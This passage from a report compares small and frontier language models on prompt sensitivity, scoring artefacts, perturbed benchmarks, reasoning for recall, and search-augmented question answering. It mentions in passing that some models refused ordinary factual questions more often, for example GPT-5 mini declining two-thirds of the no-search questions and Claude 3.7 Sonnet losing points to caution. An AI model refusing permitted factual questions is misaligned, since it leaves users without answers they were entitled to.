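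Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link with size, since a correlation in a sample this small has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The distilled DeepSeek model is also an outlier, perhaps because it tends to reason before answering and had only 32 tokens for its answer. Without it, the correlations range from about −0.4 to +0.4, still with no consistent direction. A low spread can also mean that a model is consistently poor. Mistral 7B had a spread of only 1 point on MMLU-Pro, but its accuracy was about 28 per cent.

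Most of the large spreads on short texts came from moving the instruction. This change lowered accuracy on film reviews and news topics by 6 to 47 points in all five of the models that Karmakar and Chatterjee examined more closely. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 75 to 28 per cent on news topics. Moving the instruction made little difference on the school science and MMLU-Pro questions. Someone who uses a small model to sort short messages can therefore gain more from testing a few prompts than from switching to a somewhat larger model.

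Wording also affected how often the models' responses included a usable confidence rating. On film reviews, Mistral 7B gave a readable number in 0.2 per cent of its responses with one wording and in at least 94 per cent with each of three others.

### When the scoring changes the result

Karmakar and Chatterjee found that one large apparent drop in accuracy came from their own scoring. When they asked the five models to reason step by step on the school science questions, measured average accuracy fell from 80 to 14 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The scoring program accepted an answer only if the response, or its last line, began with the right letter. Responses that reasoned first usually began with a word such as "Let" and gave the letter in the middle of a sentence.

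Karmakar and Chatterjee then rescored the same responses in two ways. Average accuracy was 76 per cent when a program searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is B". It was 81 per cent when they added "Final answer:" to each response and made the model choose one letter, so the models had lost hardly any accuracy.

The other problem was that measured calibration depended on how confidence was defined. Suppose a model gives the letter A a 6 per cent probability of being its next token and B 2 per cent, with the rest on words such as "The". Its confidence in A is 6 per cent if measured directly, but 75 per cent as a share of the probability on valid letters. Switching between these definitions changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average. For Mistral 7B on one set of film-review prompts, the error was 0.891 by one definition and 0.066 by the other.

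Karmakar and Chatterjee regard this as a choice of definition rather than a mistake. But they also used one rule to identify the model's answer when measuring confidence and another to decide whether it was correct. Using a single rule reduced the average difference to 0.114. That is still larger than the 0.03 gap between the best and worst of the ten models Salla and colleagues tested, so calibration errors from studies with different definitions can't be compared directly.

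### Typing errors, stray characters and paraphrases

The audit included no frontier models, but Romanou and colleagues tested both small and frontier models on questions changed in the same ways. They introduced typing and spacing errors, padded questions with characters such as quotation marks and blank lines, added context such as a persona, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. Of the changed questions sampled for a check, 99.8 per cent kept all the information needed to answer them.

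The table gives the loss in accuracy, in points, from the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typing and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
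| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Typing errors lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, including the frontier models'. Padding separated the groups much more clearly, lowering scores by less than 2 points for the two frontier models and by 5 to 22 points for the small ones. Padding may be the easiest weakness to work around, because a program can remove stray characters before they reach the model. Paraphrases hardly affected the small models, though GPT-4o may have made the questions tidier than a person would. Salla and colleagues tested rewording more harshly by using misleading synonyms, and their ten models lost an average of 11 per cent of their accuracy.

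Qwen3 32B lost less on average than GPT-5, but GPT-5 was at its lowest reasoning setting. Qwen3 4B also lost less than Qwen3 8B, so size doesn't predict stability any more consistently here than in the audit.

Other evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the variation between prompts was slightly higher for Llama 2 70B than for Llama 2 7B. It also reports a 45-point gap between the 70B model's best and worst prompts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger ones were less sensitive to changes in the prompt. It measured how much each combination of words in a question raised or lowered the probability of the right answer, and how far those effects shifted when the prompt changed. Most of the important effects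 shifted substantially even when the final answer stayed the same. These effects may therefore be steadier in larger models without making their answers noticeably steadier.

### Equal scores and a required format

A program that uses a model's answers often needs them in JSON, a text format with named fields. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested whether this requirement affects models that otherwise score about the same. When they could reason freely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 89.3 per cent of 100 hard competition problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model of undisclosed size, solved 88.7 per cent. Fan then had both models fill in a long JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check. As a control, Fan also asked them for the same content in ordinary prose.

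| Condition | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free step-by-step reasoning | 89.3% | 88.7% | 62.3% |
| Same content in prose | 89.0% | 80.7% | 53.7% |
| Long JSON form | 88.7% | 52.5% | 34.3% |
| Long JSON form, four times the token limit | – | 84.0% | 36% |

Sonnet and Haiku started with nearly equal scores but ended up 36 points apart. Most of Haiku's loss came from the limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49 per cent of its responses. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored less than 5 points below its original score. The original scores did not reflect the difference in the length of the models' responses. On problems that both models solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665, which left Haiku much less room for the form.

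GPT-4o mini's results are better evidence that formatting can interfere with reasoning, because none of its responses reached the limit and raising the limit hardly helped. Fan's explanation is that a model near the edge of its ability cannot solve the problem and fill in the form at the same time. In a separate run, letting GPT-4o mini solve the problem before filling in a form recovered 87 per cent of the loss. A simple form with one field for reasoning and one for the answer caused no loss for Haiku.

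The result for Sonnet is uncertain. When Fan later repeated the long-form test, Sonnet scored only 60 and 63 per cent, though its scores in the other conditions were stable. Fan attributes this to a change in how Anthropic was running the model, but a user that day would still have seen the larger model lose about 30 points too. The experiment shows that models with equal scores can differ in reliability, but not that the smaller model is always the less reliable one.

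### School problems with new names and numbers

The best-known tests of this kind use GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems that models may have seen in training. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of the problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested lost accuracy. Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 53 to 41 per cent, an early Mistral 7B from 42 to 31, and Gemma 2 9B from 87 to 79. Several Phi and Mistral models also scored lower on GSM1k, a 2024 set of newly written problems of similar difficulty.

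Changing the numbers in a question also changes the answer and sometimes makes the arithmetic harder. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, showed that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than those in the original questions. They reran the test on 20 of the open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Eight had a statistically significant drop in score when considered individually, but after a correction for testing 20 models, only Phi-2 did, falling from 60 to 40 per cent. The drop disappeared when Phi-2 wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so calculation was probably its main problem.

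The other models may also have been unstable, even though their changes in score were not statistically significant. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5 points. This consistency is some evidence of instability, but the models all answered versions of the same 100 problems, so a few unusual originals could have affected many of the scores.

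*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that stronger models mostly handled paraphrased and reformatted versions of the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o mini performed much worse when irrelevant material surrounded the problem.

### Newer generations beside frontier models

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to newer models. They made five new versions of each of 248 problems and tested 18 models in nine languages, with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. The table gives accuracy in English, with models in order of release.

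| Released | Model | Original | New names | New numbers | New numbers and an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 90.3% | 80.5% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 94.4% | 81.6% | 77.6% |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 32B | 89.1% | 84.7% | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 94.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.4% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
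| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 96.8% | – | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 27B | 98.4% | 97.2% | 93.8% | 90.7% |

Models with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in stability too, but the differences do not follow model size. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored within about a point of each other on the original problems. When the numbers in the problems were changed, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4.1 lost 14 to 15 points, while GPT-5 lost 4. Among the Gemma 3 models, the loss shrank only from 17 points at 4 billion parameters to 14 at 27 billion.

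Gemma improved greatly in one generation at the same size. When the numbers in the questions were changed, the older version's score dropped by 34 points and the newer version's by 14. Near-perfect scores cannot explain this improvement, because both versions started above 90 per cent and had plenty of room to fall. In Swahili, the older version dropped 32 points from 87 per cent, and the newer one dropped 17 points from 89 per cent.

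When the numbers in the problems were changed, Qwen3.5 27B lost 4.6 points and Qwen3 32B lost 1.4, but Qwen3.5 27B still answered more of the changed problems correctly. The loss therefore needs to be read together with the accuracy.

Testing the models in languages where they are weaker helps show whether Qwen3.5's small loss is only an effect of high scores. In Yoruba, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 both scored 74.6 per cent on the original problems, far from the maximum, and lost 5 and 7 points respectively when the numbers were changed. GPT-4.1 started at 72.6 per cent and lost 13 points. The newer small model is therefore more stable than an older large one with a similar starting score. This could be due to better arithmetic, training on problems with varied numbers, or a general ability to ignore surface details. Epoch AI's warning that developers of small models tune them for particular benchmarks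 also applies here, because the method has been public since 2024.

On English problems with new numbers, the best small model in the table was about 4 points behind Claude Sonnet 4 in spring 2025 and less than 1 point behind Gemini 3 Pro in early 2026. On problems with an irrelevant sentence added, the gap shrank from 4 points to 2.5 over the same period. These pairings are approximate, and they compare Qwen models with frontier models from different developers. Xu and colleagues tested no frontier model from 2024, so the size of the gap when Gemma 2 came out is unknown.

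There is even less evidence across generations about changes that preserve a question's meaning, such as typing errors, padding and moving the instruction. The audit included no frontier models, and Brittlebench's main comparison included only one generation of small Qwen models and one small Llama model. Neither can show whether successive releases of a small model have caught up with frontier models in handling these changes.

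## How far reasoning and search make up for missing facts

Small models' recall has barely improved at a fixed size, but users don't have to rely on recall alone. Reasoning before answering helps a model reach facts that it has stored but cannot state directly, though this adds only a little on average. A model can also search for facts it never stored. If it has been trained to search, this removes most of the gap to frontier models on simple questions, and less of it on hard ones.

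### How reasoning helps a model remember

Writing out steps clearly helps with calculations. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning also helps with questions that only require recalling a fact, such as who the tenth king of Nepal was. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, whose reasoning modes can be turned on and off, so each model had the same stored facts in both conditions. The models answered 1,000 questions from a cleaned version of SimpleQA and 1,000 simple questions built from templates.

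The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. With a large k, it shows whether a model can produce a correct answer at all, even if it rarely does. A model that answers a question correctly in 2 per cent of its attempts has a pass@1 of 2 per cent but a pass@100 of about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that less capable models benefit more. However, they measured the benefit as a percentage increase, which favours models with low starting scores. A 10-point gain is a 100 per cent increase for a model that starts at 10, but only 20 per cent for one that starts at 50. Qwen3 32B was the only small model in the study, so the result may not hold for models that fit on a phone.

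One of the two mechanisms that explain the gains is extra computation, since a model performs another round of calculation for every token it writes. When researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on single attempts at the SimpleQA questions still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent, compared with about 28 per cent for real reasoning.

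The other mechanism is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth one right. It also answered correctly with reasoning turned off when the researchers gave it the facts from its list without the answer.

Reasoning can go wrong if the model recalls false facts along the way. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4 per cent of attempts were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, but only 26.4 per cent were correct when at least one was false. Harder questions explain part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Small models store fewer facts, so they may be more prone to this problem.

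### Why the average gain is small

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared 30 models' recall of stored facts with and without reasoning. Accuracy was higher with reasoning in 18 of the 30 pairs, and the average change across all pairs was a gain of 2.3 points. On Li's line relating score to size, that gain is equivalent to about 40 per cent more parameters. It is small compared with the 30-point gap between models with 9 billion and 1,000 billion parameters.

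The gains were largest on the third and fourth of seven difficulty tiers. Recall in a model such as Qwen3.5 9B starts to fail at these tiers, so they probably contain many facts that the model has stored but can't easily retrieve. There was no gain on the most obscure facts.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence for this explanation. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but could not state directly, and only 5 to 15 per cent of those it had not stored. The model may have inferred or guessed some of the answers in the second group.

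The large gains in pass@k are compatible with Li's small average gain because Li scored one answer per question, whereas pass@100 gives full credit if any of a hundred attempts is correct. A user benefits from that correct attempt only if they can tell which one it is. Refusals also lowered Li's average, because some models declined to answer more often when they reasoned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, and Li attributes such losses largely to caution.

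Li's results give less support to the idea that weaker models benefit more. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, gained the most, at 17.3 points.

### Four steps in a search

Search can supply facts that a model has never stored, but the model has to do several things correctly. Suppose a user asks when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded:

1. The model has to recognise that it does not know the year.
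2. It has to write a query that will find the right Eliot.
3. It has to choose a reliable page from the results and read far enough to find the date.
4. It has to give the date on the page, even if another year seems more plausible.

Small models often don't search when they need to. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The smaller models had memorised fewer facts but searched less often. Even after training on successful searches by Qwen3 32B, the 1.7-billion-parameter model made 1.89 searches per question, compared with 3.02 for the larger model. The training examples may have encouraged this, because the larger model sometimes skipped searches for facts it had memorised, and the small model learned to skip them too.

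Writing a good search query also takes some knowledge of the subject. *Lucy* (Dao, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter search model, also called Lucy, that sometimes could not find information available online because it lacked the background knowledge to write a suitable query. Their 4-billion-parameter model more often corrected itself during a search, while Lucy tended to repeat a wrong assumption.

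A larger model can also search badly. *Jan-nano Technical Report* (Dao and Vu, 2025) gives two examples in which an 8-billion-parameter model restricted its search to particular years, which removed the relevant results, and then invented an answer. A 4-billion-parameter model searched without the restriction and answered correctly.

The evidence is mixed on whether small models can use a page once they have found it. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models passages that contained the answer to each question. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered only 14.6 per cent of the questions it could not answer alone, or about 21 per cent with more lenient scoring. When given a passage, it also got wrong 42 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without one.

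Those figures probably make small models look worse than they are. Pandey took the passages from a 2 per cent sample of Wikipedia and checked only that the answer's words appeared in them. That sample probably lacked the right article for most questions, so many passages may have contained the right name or date without stating the fact. The results are better evidence that irrelevant text distracts small models. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model to use the text only if it helped made almost no difference.

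Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3 1.7B did much better with good evidence. When they gave it the material that Qwen3 32B had found for questions the larger model answered correctly, it got 74.7 per cent of them right. The small model therefore had more trouble finding evidence than reading it, although it still got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

### Simple questions

Jan-nano, which Menlo Research released in 2025, is a 4-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 4B. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to search for facts, not to add to its knowledge. They trained it on 10,325 questions that each required two to four facts, with a simulated search engine that ran locally. The model could read short previews of up to ten documents and then open one.

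With a real search engine, the long-context version of Jan-nano answered 83.2 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly. The original Qwen3 4B scored 59.2 per cent with search, and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.2 per cent. Dao and Vu warn that differences in the search tools may affect these comparisons.

In *Fathom-DeepResearch*, Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025) trained another version of Qwen3 4B and compared it with other models. The table combines their SimpleQA results with Lucy's.

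| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.8% | 67.7% |
| Lucy, 1.7B | – | 78.3% |
| Jan-nano, 4B | – | 83.2% |
| Fathom-Search, 4B | – | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 84.4% |
| o3 | 49.4% | 96.0% |

The first two rows suggest that a new generation can get better at search without recalling more facts. Qwen3 4B recalled about as many facts as the larger Qwen2.5 7B but scored 17 points higher with search.

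Training for search narrowed the gap further. Qwen3 4B was 46 points behind o3 without search and 28 points behind with it, while Fathom-Search, which was trained for search, was 6 points behind. Fathom-Search still gave more incorrect answers than o3, 10 per 100 questions compared with 4.

### Harder questions

One good page is usually enough to answer a SimpleQA question, but the tests in the next table require more searching. FRAMES questions combine facts from several articles, Seal-0 questions tend to produce conflicting or unhelpful search results, and BrowseComp questions ask for facts that are very hard to find. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the results for the model of the same name, another 4-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3.

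| Model, with search | FRAMES | Seal-0 | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom-Search 4B, September 2025 | 64.8% | 22.5% | – |
| o3 | 86.8% | 49.5% | – |
| LiteResearcher 4B, April 2026 | 83.1% | 41.8% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 53.4% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5, high effort | – | 51.4% | 54.9% |

Scores for models of this size rose by 18 to 19 points on FRAMES and Seal-0 in seven months, far faster than their recall has improved. Qu and colleagues trained LiteResearcher by having it search a local copy of about 32 million web pages, which avoided the cost and delays of live searches.

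LiteResearcher nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on FRAMES. On BrowseComp, it beat Sonnet 4.5 but scored only half as high as GPT-5. Both larger models came out in 2025, so LiteResearcher probably trailed the best models of April 2026 by more.

The small models also had help reading web pages. When Fathom-Search opened a page, GPT-4.1 mini read it and returned the relevant evidence. LiteResearcher's browsing tool returned summaries instead of full pages. These scores measure a small model working with other software, so someone who runs only the small model on a laptop may get worse results.

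### The same search tool for every model

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, gave all models the same search tool. Its main results include no small open models, but do include closed models that are smaller or cheaper than their developers' leading ones. The table compares three pairs.

| Smaller and larger model | Without search | Gap | With search | Gap |
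|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and o3 | 20.5%, 57.1% | 36.6 | 66.2%, 74.8% | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 | 16.0%, 55.8% | 39.8 | 67.9%, 77.7% | 9.8 |
| Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 | 15.8%, 58.6% | 42.8 | 67.3%, 75.3% | 8.0 |

In each pair, the gap was about four to five times as large without search as with it. The two conditions used different questions, so the difference does not measure exactly how much search helped. The researchers also kept only no-search questions that five open models had all got wrong, which may have widened the gap on that test. Refusals also complicate the comparison. GPT-5 mini declined two-thirds of the no-search questions, but o4-mini declined only a tenth and trailed its larger counterpart by almost as much.

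The share of wrong answers improved even more than accuracy. These figures are calculated from the published accuracy and refusal rates with search:

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 66 | 27 | 7 |
| o3 | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 68 | 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84 | 12 | 4 |

Within one generation, OpenAI's mini model went from giving more wrong answers than its larger counterpart to giving fewer. When GPT-5 mini answered, it was right 87.5 per cent of the time, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model on the test. GPT-5 mini's remaining disadvantage was that it declined more questions.

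GPT-5 mini also made about four searches per question, nearly as many as GPT-5, so smaller models do not necessarily search too little. But GPT-5 mini may be much larger than the open models that run on a laptop.

### What search costs

Judging by figures from Qu and colleagues, an online search takes about 1.5 seconds and opening a page about 8 seconds. Four searches and four pages would therefore keep the user waiting about 38 seconds, on top of the time the model takes to write.

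Longer searches also use more tokens. When Singh and colleagues rewarded Fathom-Search for exploring more sources, its average output rose from 5,500 to 14,500 tokens. Accuracy rose by about 7 points on FRAMES but by less than 2 on SimpleQA. Long outputs can be a problem on a home computer, where the model's weights leave little of the graphics card's memory for the conversation.

When a model uses web search, its answer depends on the search engine and its sources. Qwen3 4B, without extra training, scored from 57.5 to 67.7 per cent on SimpleQA in three different search set-ups. A model that follows its sources faithfully also repeats their errors. Web search sends queries to an outside service, which partly defeats the purpose of running a model privately, and it does not work offline. Searching files stored on the user's own machine avoids both problems but covers far fewer facts.

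Searching only when necessary could reduce these drawbacks, but small models are poor at judging when that is. Liu and colleagues estimated each model's confidence on every query and let it answer from memory the queries it was most confident about. The table gives the resulting loss in points on questions that combine facts from different articles.

| Share of queries answered from memory | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 1.7B, two trained versions |
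|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.8 and 9.0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 15.0 and 14.5 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 22.0 and 18.0 |

The 32-billion-parameter model could skip a tenth of its searches with almost no loss of accuracy, while the 1.7-billion-parameter models became less accurate even when they skipped searches only for the few facts they seemed surest of.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained small models to search every time, using only training examples in which the larger model had looked facts up instead of relying on memory. On the same kind of question, this raised Qwen3 1.7B's score from 47.9 to 57.6, close to the 60.3 of Qwen3 32B. When the researchers made a tenth of the searches fail, models trained this way lost about 2 points, compared with 12 for the others.

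The gap remained wider on harder tests. On a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 10.0 and Qwen3 32B scored 21.0. The method also worked less consistently outside the Qwen family. It raised Llama 3.2 3B's scores on most tests but lowered its score from 20.6 to 14.4 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four facts.
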